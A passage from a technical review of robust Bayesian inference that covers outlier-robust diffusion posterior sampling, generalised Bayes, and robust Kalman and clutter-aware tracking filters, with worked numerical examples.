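This has the same structure as the low-rank covariance in the previous section, but the error patterns come from the forward model and depend on the proposed scene. For example, if a range finder's scale factor is uncertain by 2%, all its readings share an error of about 4 cm when the wall is 2 m away and 20 cm when it is 10 m away.

Shangguan and Goyal tested the method on photographs of faces with motion blur. Two existing samplers that used the average blur kernel scored 17.7 and 17.0 dB. Adding the new structured covariance raised these to 28.8 and 26.5 dB, compared with 30.7 and 27.7 dB when the samplers were given the true kernel. BlindDPS, which inferred the kernel, scored 22.1 dB. In a smaller test with one of the samplers, increasing $\sigma$ instead gave at most 23.4 dB, while the structured covariance gave 26.6 dB.

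The method requires the mean and covariance of the blur kernels in advance. Its results changed little when the covariance was wrong by 20%, but Shangguan and Goyal did not test kernels from a different population, which would more closely match an unanticipated corruption.

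## Down-weighting bad measurements when the prior is a diffusion model

The samplers that average over an unknown blur still assume that all other errors are Gaussian. A few faulty detector elements can therefore spoil the whole image, as one long reading spoiled the wall estimate. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the diffusion prior and weights each measurement according to its residual.

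### The likelihood gradient in diffusion posterior sampling

A diffusion model learns from clean images with Gaussian noise added at many levels. At step $t$, the noisy version of a scene $s$ is

$$s_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,s + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\xi, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $a_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases. A network learns the gradient $\nabla\log p_t(s_t)$, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more plausible. To generate a new image, a program follows this gradient from pure noise back to $t=0$.

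To sample from the posterior instead, the program needs the gradient of $\log p_t(s_t\mid x)$, where $x$ is the measured data. Bayes' rule splits it in two:

$$\nabla\log p_t(s_t\mid x) = \nabla\log p_t(s_t) + \nabla\log p(x\mid s_t).$$

The network supplies the first term. The second would require averaging the likelihood over every clean scene that could have led to $s_t$. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, take the shortcut that ReGAL also uses and evaluate the likelihood only at the network's denoised estimate

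$$\hat s(s_t) = \frac{s_t + (1-a_t)\,\nabla\log p_t(s_t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}.$$

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) handles Gaussian and Poisson noise as well as nonlinear forward models. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) applies it to electrical impedance tomography.

According to *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024), the approximation can become inaccurate at the noisiest steps. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the prior is $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the sensor measures $s$ directly with a noise scale of 0.05. The correct likelihood of $x$ given $s_t$ then has variance $0.05^2 + (1-a_t)$, but DPS uses only $0.05^2$. Its likelihood gradient is therefore too strong by a factor of 397 when $a_t = 0.01$, falling to 1.4 when $a_t = 0.999$. In practice, programs multiply the likelihood gradient by a hand-tuned guidance scale, so their output is not an exact sample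 from the stated posterior.

### Generalised Bayes

The weights that Yang and colleagues use change the likelihood into something that need not be a likelihood at all. The justification comes from generalised Bayes, which updates beliefs with a loss $\ell(s,x)$ in place of the negative log-likelihood:

$$p(s\mid x)\;\propto\;p(s)\,e^{-\tau\,\ell(s,x)}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how much the data count against the prior.

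Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derive this rule with $\tau$ absorbed into the loss. They look for the distribution $\nu$ over scenes that minimises

$$\mathbb E_\nu[\ell(s,x)] + \mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,p).$$

The first term favours scenes that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises moving away from the prior. The sum equals the KL divergence from $\nu$ to the normalised version of $p(s)\,e^{-\ell}$, plus a constant, so that distribution is the minimiser. They also prove that the penalty has to be the KL divergence for the final beliefs to be the same whether two measurements arrive together or one after the other. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating.

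A standard alternative to the log-likelihood is the density-power loss. For a model density $f(x\mid s)$ and a constant $\beta>0$, it is

$$\ell_\beta(s,x) = -\frac1\beta f(x\mid s)^\beta + \frac{1}{1+\beta}\int f(z\mid s)^{1+\beta}\,dz.$$

As $\beta$ approaches 0, this loss becomes the negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant. For Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation, the integral doesn't depend on the scene, and the loss multiplies each reading's usual gradient by $f^\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reading one standard deviation off gets 78% of the weight of a perfect reading, and a reading three standard deviations off gets 11%. The 5.00 m reading in the wall example gets about $10^{-391}$ of that weight.

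However, $\tau$ no longer has an obvious value. Densities depend on units, so switching the wall program from metres to millimetres divides this loss by about 32. If $\tau$ stays the same, the posterior becomes 5.6 times wider, even though the sensor has not changed. The same switch would only add a constant to a log-likelihood. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) therefore stresses that the weight of the loss must be calibrated against the prior for the posterior to keep its probabilistic meaning.

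*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) proves that a loss-based posterior is also an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. The density-power loss for the wall and the Geman–McClure loss both fail this test because they level off for large residuals, so the area under $e^{-\tau\ell}$ is infinite.

### How far bad data can move the posterior

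The influence of a measurement, as defined earlier, describes its pull on a single estimate. The posterior influence function (PIF) measures the effect of corruption on the whole posterior. If $x_*$ is the clean data and $x$ the corrupted data,

$$\mathrm{PIF}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(s\mid x_*)\,\|\,p(s\mid x)\bigr).$$

Yang and colleagues call a posterior outlier-robust if this quantity stays below some finite limit for every possible $x$.

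Suppose the fifth wall reading should have been 2.00 m. Under Gaussian noise, changing it to 5.00 m moves the posterior by 0.6 m without changing its width, and the PIF is $0.6^2/(2\times0.0005) = 360$. Changing it to 50 m gives a PIF of about 92,000, and the PIF has no upper limit. With the Gaussian-uniform mixture from earlier, the 5.00 m reading gives a PIF of about 0.01, because the posterior just loses one good reading.

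For DPS with a linear forward model and Gaussian noise, Yang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{PIF}(x)\;\le\;C\,\|x_*-x\|^2.$$

They call this stability, because a small measurement error can cause only a small change. The proof uses the fact that the Gaussian likelihood gradient changes in proportion to the data, and sums the squared difference between the two gradients over all the denoising steps. But the bound grows with the squared error, so it gives little protection against outliers. If 1% of the measurements have errors 30 times the usual size, the expected squared error and the bound are both ten times as large, and if 5% do, they are 46 times as large.

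### The robust version

Robust diffusion posterior sampling replaces the Gaussian loss with a weighted one. Apart from constants, it is

$$\ell = \sum_i w(r_i)\,\frac{r_i^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad w(r) = \left(1+\frac{r^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1/2},$$

where $r_i$ is the difference between measurement $i$ and its predicted value for the denoised scene. The threshold $c$ sets where the weight begins to fall noticeably. The table compares the influence of a measurement under the two losses, in units of $c/\sigma^2$.

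| Residual | Weight | Influence, Gaussian loss | Influence, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0.707 | 1 | 0.53 |
| $10c$ | 0.0995 | 10 | 0.50 |
| $100c$ | 0.0100 | 100 | 0.50 |

The weight is almost exactly inversely proportional to the residual, so the influence approaches a constant as the residual grows. The method therefore behaves like Huber's loss rather than the Student-t.

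Yang and colleagues prove that the posterior is outlier-robust for linear problems if the weighted residual $|r\,w(r)|$ and the quantity $|r^2w'(r)|$ both stay bounded. They need the second condition because the weight changes with the scene and so contributes to the gradient. For the weight above, neither quantity exceeds $c$. The theorem guarantees only that the PIF is finite, since its upper bound on the PIF contains the factor $e^{T\beta_{\max}}$, where $T$ is the length of the noising process and $\beta_{\max}$ is its fastest rate. For the commonly chosen values $T=1$ and $\beta_{\max}=20$, that factor alone is about $5\times10^8$.

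No fixed $c$ would suit the whole process, because all the residuals are large while the denoised scene is still rough. The program therefore resets $c$ at every step:

1. Compute the denoised estimate $\hat s(s_t)$ and the measurements it predicts.
2. Subtract these from the actual measurements to get the residuals $r_i$.
3. Set $c$ to a chosen quantile of the absolute residuals, by default the 75th percentile.
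4. Compute the weights and the gradient of the weighted loss.
5. Subtract that gradient, times the guidance scale, from the prior gradient and take one denoising step.

(The published pseudocode leaves out the minus sign in the definition of the loss, so a program that copied it literally would move away from the data.)

On clean data with Gaussian noise, the 75th percentile is about 1.15 noise scales once the scene estimate is correct, so a good measurement that is off by one noise scale gets a weight of 0.75. For the five wall readings, minimizing the weighted loss puts the wall at 2.010 m, the same as the median.

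The quantile also limits how much corruption the method can withstand. If more than a quarter of the measurements are bad, the 75th percentile is the residual of a bad measurement, and $c$ grows with the corruption. The proof assumes a fixed weight function and doesn't cover this case. If the wall readings are 1.98, 2.00, 2.02, 5.00 and 5.00 m, the median is still 2.02 m, but the weighted loss gives 2.88 m, not much better than the average of 3.20 m.

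### Results with Gaussian noise, heavy tails and outliers

The main test, on 100 objects, was a linear version of inverse scattering, which reconstructs an object from the light it scatters. Yang and colleagues added Gaussian noise, Student-t noise with 2.2 degrees of freedom, or Gaussian noise with outliers in 1% of the measurements. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in dB for DPS and three other diffusion samplers, each with and without the weights.

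| Sampler | Gaussian | Student-t | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 26.26 | 21.53 | 19.37 |
| DPS, robust | 26.01 | 23.84 | 25.24 |
| LGD | 24.16 | 18.80 | 17.81 |
| LGD, robust | 24.88 | 21.83 | 25.02 |
| ΠGDM | 24.23 | 21.17 | 15.14 |
| ΠGDM, robust | 23.67 | 22.23 | 22.49 |
| PnPDM | 25.77 | 20.38 | 15.33 |
| PnPDM, robust | 23.94 | 22.15 | 23.45 |

When the measurements contain outliers, the weights improve reconstructions by 5.9 to 8.1 dB and bring DPS to within about 1 dB of its result on clean data. They add almost no computing time (30.4 seconds per reconstruction, against 30.2). On clean data, they make reconstructions slightly worse for DPS, but by as much as 1.8 dB for PnPDM.

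The gains under Student-t noise are smaller. Yang and colleagues explain that a moderately large error is harder to tell from ordinary noise than a gross outlier is. But they matched the standard deviation of the Student-t noise to that of the Gaussian noise, and with 2.2 degrees of freedom, rare huge errors account for most of that standard deviation. The typical error is only about a third as large as in the Gaussian test, so a likelihood of the right shape and scale could extract more information from these data than from the Gaussian ones. The paper doesn't include the obvious comparison, DPS with a Student-t likelihood.

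The weights also helped little, by at most 0.3 dB, when the true noise was two, four or eight times the assumed scale. No measurement stands out in that case, and inferring $\sigma$ is the more direct remedy.

Yang and colleagues also ran three tasks on photographs of faces: filling in a missing square, removing blur, and phase retrieval, which recovers an image from the magnitudes of its Fourier transform. The table gives LPIPS, a learned measure of the perceived difference from the true image, so lower is better. Outliers affected 5% of the measurements in the first two tasks and 1% in the third.

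| Task and method | Gaussian | Student-t | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing square: DPS | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Missing square: DPS, robust | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Blur: DPS | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Blur: DPS, robust | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Phase retrieval: DPS | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Phase retrieval: DPS, robust | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Phase retrieval is nonlinear, so the theory doesn't cover it, but the weights still helped. The size of the outliers is unclear because the paper describes it once as a multiple of the ordinary noise and once as a multiple of the signal's full range.

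#### Changing the weight function and the quantile

On inverse scattering with outliers, Huber weights reached 24.73 dB and the standard weights reached 25.24 dB. With the other two kinds of noise, the results were practically equal. One would expect this, since both losses limit the influence to a constant.

The quantile mattered only when it was very low. With outliers, the 10th percentile gave 22.63 dB because it discounted many good measurements. The 25th gave 24.96 dB, and the 50th, 75th and 95th all gave about 25.2 dB. But only 1% of these measurements were bad, so even the 95th percentile fell among the good ones. With 10% outliers, the 95th percentile would fall among the bad ones, and the method could lose most of its protection.

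Another test used 90 receivers instead of 360. The gain with outliers rose from 5.9 to 6.8 dB, because each bad measurement matters more when there are fewer good ones.

### Real details that look like outliers

A large residual can also mean that the measurement is right and the prior is wrong. Suppose the prior predicts a pixel's brightness as 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the camera measures 0.90 with a noise scale of 0.05. With a Gaussian likelihood, the estimate is 0.70. With the weighted loss and $c$ at 1.15 noise scales, it is 0.53, so the measurement has almost no effect. If the pixel is part of a small scar, the reconstruction will show smooth skin instead.

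Larger details are safer because the limited pulls of their pixels add up. If 14 pixels share one unknown brightness and all read 0.90, the estimate rises to 0.86. Unfortunately, the pulls of 14 pixels behind a raindrop add up in the same way. The weights treat the measurements as independent, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not focus on correlated or spatially varying noise.

A diffusion prior makes such errors hard to notice because it fills the region with realistic detail, where a simpler prior might leave a blurred patch. Some image scores even improve as a result. The Fréchet inception distance, which the team also reports, compares the reconstructions as a group with real images, so a plausible but invented feature may not worsen it. LPIPS does compare each reconstruction with the true image, but the test images were similar to the prior's training data, so few would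 have contained anything that had almost no probability under the prior.

Drawing several samples could reveal the problem if the samples differed wherever the program had discounted the data. The team shows multiple samples for some faces but doesn't measure whether their spread matches the actual errors. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* gives reason to doubt that it does, arguing that DPS tends to maximise the posterior rather than sample from it. A program used for medical or safety purposes should therefore also output a map of the weights, so the user can see which parts of the image come mainly from the prior.

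A robust loss is still needed when the sampler is more exact. *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) proves posterior consistency for a method that uses the data in each singular direction of the linear forward model where their signal-to-noise ratio is high enough, and relies on the prior in the others. If a program calculates that ratio from an assumed noise level, an outlier in a direction where the method uses the data still has its full effect.

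### The distributional consistency loss

Webber and Reader (2025), in *Distributional Consistency Loss*, change the data term for a different reason. A flexible model that minimises squared error will eventually reproduce the noise in every pixel. Their loss avoids this by asking only that the residuals as a group look like the assumed noise:

1. For each measurement, compute its percentile $u_i$ under the noise distribution that the current scene implies. If the scene is right, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model has fitted the noise, they cluster at 0.5.
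2. Transform each percentile to $\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i}$, which would follow a standard logistic distribution if the percentiles were uniform.
3. Sort these values, sort an equal number of random draws from the logistic distribution, and average the absolute differences between the two lists.

Many scenes, including some wrong ones, have nearly zero loss. For example, if the noise is symmetric, reversing the sign of every residual leaves the residuals' distribution unchanged but gives a scene that is off by twice the noise. The choice among these scenes therefore depends on the prior. In a deblurring test that used a learned denoiser as the prior, but not a diffusion sampler, the new loss reached 27.5 dB, compared with 26.9 dB for squared error, and its result depended much less on the weight given to the prior.

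The loss does not resist outliers when the assumed noise is Gaussian. If a measurement is $z$ noise scales from its prediction, the transformed percentile is about $z^2/2$ plus small terms. Webber and Reader point out that the loss therefore gives nearly the same updates as squared error when the prediction is far off. They intend this to help a poor initial estimate improve quickly, but it also means a measurement 60 noise scales off influences the estimate as strongly as it would under a Gaussian likelihood.

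Their own tests with a wrong noise model agree. They denoised an image while assuming independent Gaussian noise of a fixed scale, clipped to the valid brightness range. The true noise differed in one of three ways:

- Up to 25% of the pixels had five times the assumed noise scale.
- The noise was correlated between neighbouring pixels, with its overall strength unchanged.
- The noise scale depended on the brightness of the clean image.

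In all three cases, the new loss degraded about as gradually as squared error. It lost most of its advantage when the noise was correlated. But squared error is a weak baseline for robustness, and the tests did not include a robust loss. Webber and Reader say their method needs many independent measurements and a known noise distribution, and that it is not meant for problems such as filling in missing regions.

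The two methods address different errors, and it may be possible to combine them. If the percentiles came from a Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, the transformed value would grow only as $\nu\log|z|$ for large residuals, so the pull of a measurement would fall as $\nu/|z|$. At 60 noise scales and $\nu = 4$, the pull would be 0.07 instead of 60. Webber and Reader tested only Gaussian, clipped Gaussian and Poisson models, so we don't know whether this version would work in practice.

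## Tracking over time through clutter and outliers

The methods described so far interpret one set of data at a time. A tracker follows an object over many readings. It adjusts each posterior for the object's movement and uses the result as the prior for the next reading, so one bad update can spoil the interpretation of later good readings.

### A bad reading in a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the standard tracker for linear motion and Gaussian errors. It stores an estimate and a variance. Between readings, it moves the estimate according to a motion model and adds a process variance $Q$, because the object may not move exactly as predicted. If the prediction is $\hat d$ with variance $P$, and the sensor has variance $R$, a reading $x$ changes the estimate and its variance to

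$$\hat d + K(x-\hat d) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-K)P, \qquad\text{where}\quad K = \frac{P}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the filter predicts that an object is 2.00 m away, with $P = 0.01$ m², and the range finder has the same 5 cm noise scale as before, so $R = 0.0025$ m². The gain $K$ is 0.8, and a reading of 5.00 m moves the estimate to 4.40 m. The stated standard deviation falls from 10 cm to 4.5 cm, exactly as it would after a good reading.

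If $Q$ is 0.008 m² and the next readings are all 2.00 m, the estimate falls to 2.48, 2.10 and then 2.02 m. A filter for a slower object would have a lower gain. With a gain of 0.1, the bad reading would move the estimate by only 30 cm, but the error would take 22 good readings to fall to 3 cm. If the filter also estimated speed, part of the jump would enter the speed estimate and make the next predicted position wrong too.

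Screening out surprising readings makes the first update safer but can make a mistake permanent. Once the estimate is at 4.40 m, a correct reading of 2.00 m lies 21 standard deviations from the prediction, so a strict screen would discard it.

### Weighting the likelihood

Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, multiply the log-likelihood of each reading by a squared weight $W^2$ that depends on its distance from the prediction. The result is no longer an ordinary likelihood, but generalised Bayes permits such a loss. Multiplying a Gaussian log-likelihood by $W^2$ has the same effect on the estimate as dividing the measurement variance by $W^2$, so the update keeps its simple form. One of their weights, the inverse multi-quadratic with distances measured in noise scales, gives

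$$W^2 = \left(1+\frac{(x-\hat d)^2}{R\,c^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

With $c = 3$, the 5.00 m reading has $W^2 = 1/401$. Its effective variance rises from 0.0025 to about 1.0 m², the gain falls to 0.0099, and the estimate moves only to 2.03 m. The standard deviation stays close to 10 cm, as it should when a reading provides almost no information.

The estimate depends on the units of $c$. The paper also defines a version that measures the distance in the units of the data. With $c = 3$ m, that version gives the reading a squared weight of one half, and the estimate moves to 4.00 m.

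Moderate errors again do the most damage. Under the first version, a reading that is off by $r$ moves the estimate by

$$\frac{P\,r}{P+R+r^2/c^2},$$

which is largest when $r$ is 34 cm. Such a reading moves the estimate by 13 cm, over four times as far as the reading that is 3 m too long.

Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that this weight bounds the corrupted reading's effect on the posterior, whereas the effect grows without limit under the ordinary Kalman filter. In the example, the posterior influence function defined earlier falls from 1,440 to about 0.4. The theorem assumes that only the latest reading is corrupt, so it doesn't cover a long run of bad readings.

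In their main tracking test, the team simulated an object moving in two dimensions for 1,000 steps and repeated the simulation 500 times. The measurements had either Student-t noise or Gaussian noise with one reading in twenty centred on twice the true position. The weighted filter tracked the object well in both cases and took no longer than the Kalman filter. A variational filter that infers whether each reading is an outlier tracked the object well with the doubled positions but not with the Student-t noise, and took 2.0 to 3.7 times as long as the Kalman filter. Another variational filter, which infers the measurement covariance, did poorly in both cases. The team tuned the methods' settings, including the number of iterations, on the first simulated run, so the exact slowdowns partly reflect that tuning.

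The filter assumes that the designer knows $R$ and $Q$, and that the posterior has a single peak. Duran-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't robust to outliers in the object's motion.

### Student-t filters and outlier indicators

The squared weight above is 0.9 times the Student-t weight with $\nu = 9$. But a Student-t filter computes its weight from the updated estimate, so it needs the repeated reweighting described earlier. For the 5.00 m reading with $\nu = 4$, starting from full weight, the successive estimates are 4.40, 2.36, 2.02 and finally 2.017 m. The weighted filter avoids this repetition by computing its weight once, from the prediction.

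An indicator filter instead asks whether each reading is good or bad. In the version that Chughtai (2024), in *Robust Filtering*, developed, each measurement has a hidden variable equal to 1 if it is good and to a tiny number $\epsilon$ if it is not. With even prior odds, the probability that a measurement is good is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(\tfrac12(z^2-\rho^2)\right)}, \qquad \rho^2 = -\log\epsilon,$$

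where $z^2$ is its expected squared residual in noise scales. Chughtai's default of $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ puts the threshold at 3.7 noise scales. Two rounds are enough to reject the 5.00 m reading, and the estimate stays at 2.00 m.

Separate indicators matter when several sensors take measurements at once. Many older filters assign one weight to all the measurements, so they discard good ones along with bad ones. If six sensors each fail independently 30% of the time, all six are good in only 12% of steps. In Chughtai's simulations of such a tracker, error rose much faster with the failure rate for filters with a shared weight than for filters that treated each measurement separately.

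An exact treatment of $m$ indicators would need $2^m$ Kalman filters, one for each combination of good and bad sensors. The variational approximation avoids this by treating the indicators and the object's state as independent. In its direct form, its computation time still grows with the cube of the number of measurements. If the sensors' errors are independent, the filter can process the measurements one after another, and the time grows only linearly.

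Chughtai also tested the filters on real data from radio beacons at three sites in a university. A tag carried along a known path measured its distance to at most 4 of 11 beacons at a time. For a fair comparison, he modified the older filters to treat each beacon separately. The table gives the root-mean-square position error.

| Filter | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
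| Student-t | 0.16 m | 0.16 m | 9.26 m | 0.21–0.25 s |
| Indicator for each measurement | 0.15 m | 0.10 m | 0.36 m | 0.06–0.08 s |

Two other filters had errors between 0.11 and 0.40 m and took 0.17 to 0.28 seconds. At the third site, obstacles made some measured distances too long, and the Student-t filter lost track of the tag. At the other two, most of the "outliers" were missing readings. A real system usually knows which beacons did not respond and can leave them out, so those two sites provide little evidence about readings that look valid but are wrong. The reduction in run time is the more general result.

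Fixed thresholds work in these trackers partly because the prediction is usually good. Chughtai, Tahir and Uppal (2022) explain in *Bayesian Heuristics for Robust Spatial Perception* that without a prediction, a fixed threshold can reject every measurement. For example, an indicator method that starts at the average of the five wall readings with a threshold of 3.7 rejects all five.

One of the paper's remedies resets $\rho^2$ in every round to the weighted mean of the squared residuals. For the wall, this mean is 575 in the first round. The good readings have squared residuals between 135 and 155, and the bad one has 2,300, so the method separates them at once and the estimate moves to 2.0025 m. A Student-t version adapts its scale in a similar way. In tests on aligning point clouds with up to 90% false matches, the adaptive methods were about as accurate as graduated non-convexity and generally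 faster. The paper did not test them in a tracker, but they could help one that is starting up or has lost its object for a while.

### Poisson clutter and data association

A radar or lidar often returns several readings in one scan, some of them from rain, reflections or objects that the tracker isn't following. The static mixture used for the wall would treat each reading separately and could attribute two to the same object. Trackers usually assume that an object produces at most one reading per scan, so the more probable it is that one reading came from the object, the less probable it is that any other did.

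In the standard model, the sensor detects the object with probability $P_D$. The number of false readings in a stretch of length $V$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\kappa V$, where the constant $\kappa$ is the clutter density. These readings are scattered evenly and independently over the stretch.

If a scan contains $n$ readings, there are $n+1$ explanations. Either reading $i$ came from the object and the other $n-1$ are clutter, or the sensor missed the object and all $n$ are clutter. Apart from a common factor, their probabilities are

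$$P_D\,\mathcal N(x_i;\,\hat d,\,P+R)\,\kappa^{n-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-P_D)\,\kappa^n.$$

The variance is $P+R$ because both the prediction and the sensor can be wrong. Dividing by $\kappa^n$ gives the weights

$$\beta_i \propto \frac{P_D}{\kappa}\,\mathcal N(x_i;\,\hat d,\,P+R), \qquad \beta_0 \propto 1-P_D.$$

Suppose the prediction is again 2.00 m with $P = 0.01$, the detection probability is 0.9, and there are 0.1 false readings per metre. The sensor returns readings of 2.05 m and 2.30 m.

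| Explanation | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The 2.05 m reading is the object | 29.06 | 0.967 |
| The 2.30 m reading is the object | 0.88 | 0.029 |
| The sensor missed the object | 0.10 | 0.003 |

Probabilistic data association, which Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse introduced in 1975, averages the residuals using these probabilities instead of choosing one explanation. The average is 5.7 cm, which is multiplied by the usual gain. The estimate becomes 2.046 m, compared with 2.040 m if the 2.05 m reading were known to be the right one. The standard deviation is 5.6 cm instead of 4.5 cm, because the variance includes how much the explanations differ.

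Raising the clutter density from 0.1 to ten false readings per metre increases the probability of a missed detection from 0.3% to 25%, because a false reading near 2.05 m is then quite likely.

Averaging works less well when two explanations are equally good. If the readings are 1.80 and 2.20 m, each gets a probability of nearly one half, and the estimate stays at 2.00 m, where there is no reading. The standard deviation of 17 cm reflects the ambiguity, but a planner that uses only the estimate ignores it. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps the explanations separate until later readings favour one of them. With two readings per scan, each scan has three possible explanations, which makes about 59,000 combinations after ten scans, so practical programs delete the unlikely ones and merge those that have become similar.

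### Several targets and an unknown clutter rate

When the tracker follows several objects, it also has to consider which object produced each reading. Suppose a second object has a predicted distance of 2.30 m with the same variance. Joint probabilistic data association considers all the ways to assign the two readings to the two objects, with no reading assigned twice. The probability that the 2.30 m reading belongs to the first object falls from 2.9% to about 0.3%, because the reading matches the second object's predicted distance. There are 7 possible assignments for two objects and two readings, but about 235 million for ten and ten, so larger problems need approximations.

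This still assumes that the program knows how many objects there are. Random finite set filters treat the scene as a set whose size is also unknown. The simplest, Ronald Mahler's probability hypothesis density (PHD) filter, stores a function $v(s)$ whose integral over any region is the expected number of objects there. If $v^-$ is the prediction, the update is

$$v(s) = \left[1-P_D+\sum_i \frac{P_D\,p(x_i\mid s)}{\kappa+\int P_D\,p(x_i\mid s')\,v^-(s')\,ds'}\right]v^-(s).$$

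The term $1-P_D$ keeps part of each predicted object's weight in case the sensor missed the object. Each reading then adds a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well the predicted objects explain it compared with clutter.

If $v^-$ describes one expected object near 2.00 m, the reading of 2.05 m contributes 0.97 objects and the reading of 2.30 m contributes 0.47. With 0.10 for a missed detection, the expected number of objects is 1.53. The PHD filter gives the 2.30 m reading much more weight than probabilistic data association did because its prior allows two objects to be close together.

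A wrong clutter density therefore changes the estimated number of objects as well as their positions. If the designer sets $\kappa$ to 1 per metre instead of 0.1, the 2.30 m reading contributes only 0.08. Setting the density too low adds false objects, and setting it too high hides real ones. A fixed value is risky because rain can change the true density within minutes.

The simplest way to infer the clutter density is to put a Gamma prior on it and count the readings that no object explains. Suppose the prior is worth ten scans of a 10 m range with one false reading each. If the next ten scans contain five false readings each, the estimated density rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per metre. This is still below the true density, which is now 0.5, so the program should gradually give older scans less weight. It also can't be certain which readings are clutter, so it has to add up each reading's probability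 of being clutter instead of counting.

In 2011, Mahler, Ba-Tuong Vo and Ba-Ngu Vo described a more complete solution within the random finite set framework. Their filter treats the sources of clutter as a second kind of object, with their own number and detection probability, and estimates both kinds together. It distinguishes them largely by their behaviour over time. A real object should reappear near its predicted position, while Poisson clutter appears somewhere new in each scan. A fixed reflection also reappears where predicted, so it can still be mistaken for a real object.

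### When the filter rejects a real change

A robust tracker can also fail by rejecting correct readings. Suppose the true distance jumps from 2.00 to 5.00 m because someone opens a door and the range finder now measures the far wall of the next room. Every reading from then on is about 5.00 m, but a filter designed to reject outliers may treat all of them as errors. *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter* (2020) points out that filters built to resist bad readings respond even less to such a change than the ordinary Kalman filter does.

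The table shows how many readings of exactly 5.00 m each filter needs before its estimate is within 5 cm, with $Q = 0.008$ m² throughout. The threshold filters ignore any reading beyond a fixed number of standard deviations.

| Filter | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Kalman filter | 3 |
| Weighted filter, $c = 3$ | 16 |
| Threshold of 3, measured in sensor noise scales | never |
| Threshold of 2.58, measured against $P+R$ | 169 |
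| The same, with the variance doubled after each rejection | 8 |

The weighted filter recovers because it gives every reading some weight, but its estimate of its own uncertainty is far too small while it is recovering. After ten readings, its distance estimate is 3.38 m with a standard deviation of 23 cm, so the true distance is seven standard deviations away.

The filter in the third row uses another weight that Duran-Martin and colleagues propose. It compares the residual only with the sensor's noise, so it keeps rejecting the readings no matter how uncertain its prediction becomes. In their test with doubled positions, this version usually tracked well but had very large errors in some runs. This kind of lockout is a plausible cause. Measuring the residual against $P+R$ lets the filter recover eventually, since $P$ grows with each rejection.

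*Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) speeds this up by inflating the variance after each rejection. Its threshold rejects about 1% of good readings. But a long run of bad readings will also get through, because each rejection widens the range of readings the filter accepts. Doubling the variance, as in the last row, would let a false reading of 5.00 m through if it lasted eight steps.

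The failure is easy to detect in a simulation, where the truth is available. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) counts a robust filter as having diverged if its squared error, after an initial settling period, ever exceeds the largest error of the ordinary Kalman filter in any trial. A working tracker has to rely on its residuals. If a tenth of readings are bad and the threshold also rejects 1% of the good ones, the probability of five rejections in a row is about 1 in 65,000. A program can raise an alarm then, and agreement among the rejected readings is further evidence of a real change.

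A better fix is to include sudden jumps in the motion model and compare the probability that a surprising reading came from a jump with the probability that it is clutter. Suppose the object jumps to a random place within 10 m once in every 1,000 steps, while 10% of readings are independent clutter over the same range. After one reading of 5.00 m, the odds are about 110 to 1 in favour of clutter. After two, they are nearly 3 to 1 in favour of a jump, and after three they are 900 to 1. A filter that keeps both explanations therefore recovers from a jump about as fast as the ordinary Kalman filter, without following every isolated error.

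*Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter* uses this approach. Each particle represents one possible history of which readings were bad and when the object's state changed suddenly. Given that history, the problem is linear and Gaussian, so an ordinary Kalman filter can calculate the rest exactly. The posterior can have several peaks while the evidence is ambiguous. Some changes take longer to identify. If a car brakes suddenly, its speed changes at once, but its position takes several readings to differ noticeably from the prediction.

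Like the odds for the repeated obstacle readings earlier, these odds assume independent errors, so the filter will also follow a persistent false reading unless a second sensor contradicts it. Chughtai simulated long-lasting faults in one of two sensors at a time. For every fault duration he tried, a filter that rejected only the faulty sensor had lower errors than one that rejected both sensors whenever either looked wrong.

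## Training networks to predict their own noise

A tracker can compare each reading with its own prediction, but a network that estimates depth from one photograph cannot check its estimates this way during use, because the true depth is unknown. Engineers therefore often train the network to output two numbers per pixel, a depth estimate and a noise scale, hoping that the noise scale will grow when the photograph is poor.

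### The heteroscedastic loss

Let the network map an input $x$ to an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a noise scale $\sigma(x)$. For a true value $y$, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

$$\ell = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma(x)^2} + \log\sigma(x).$$

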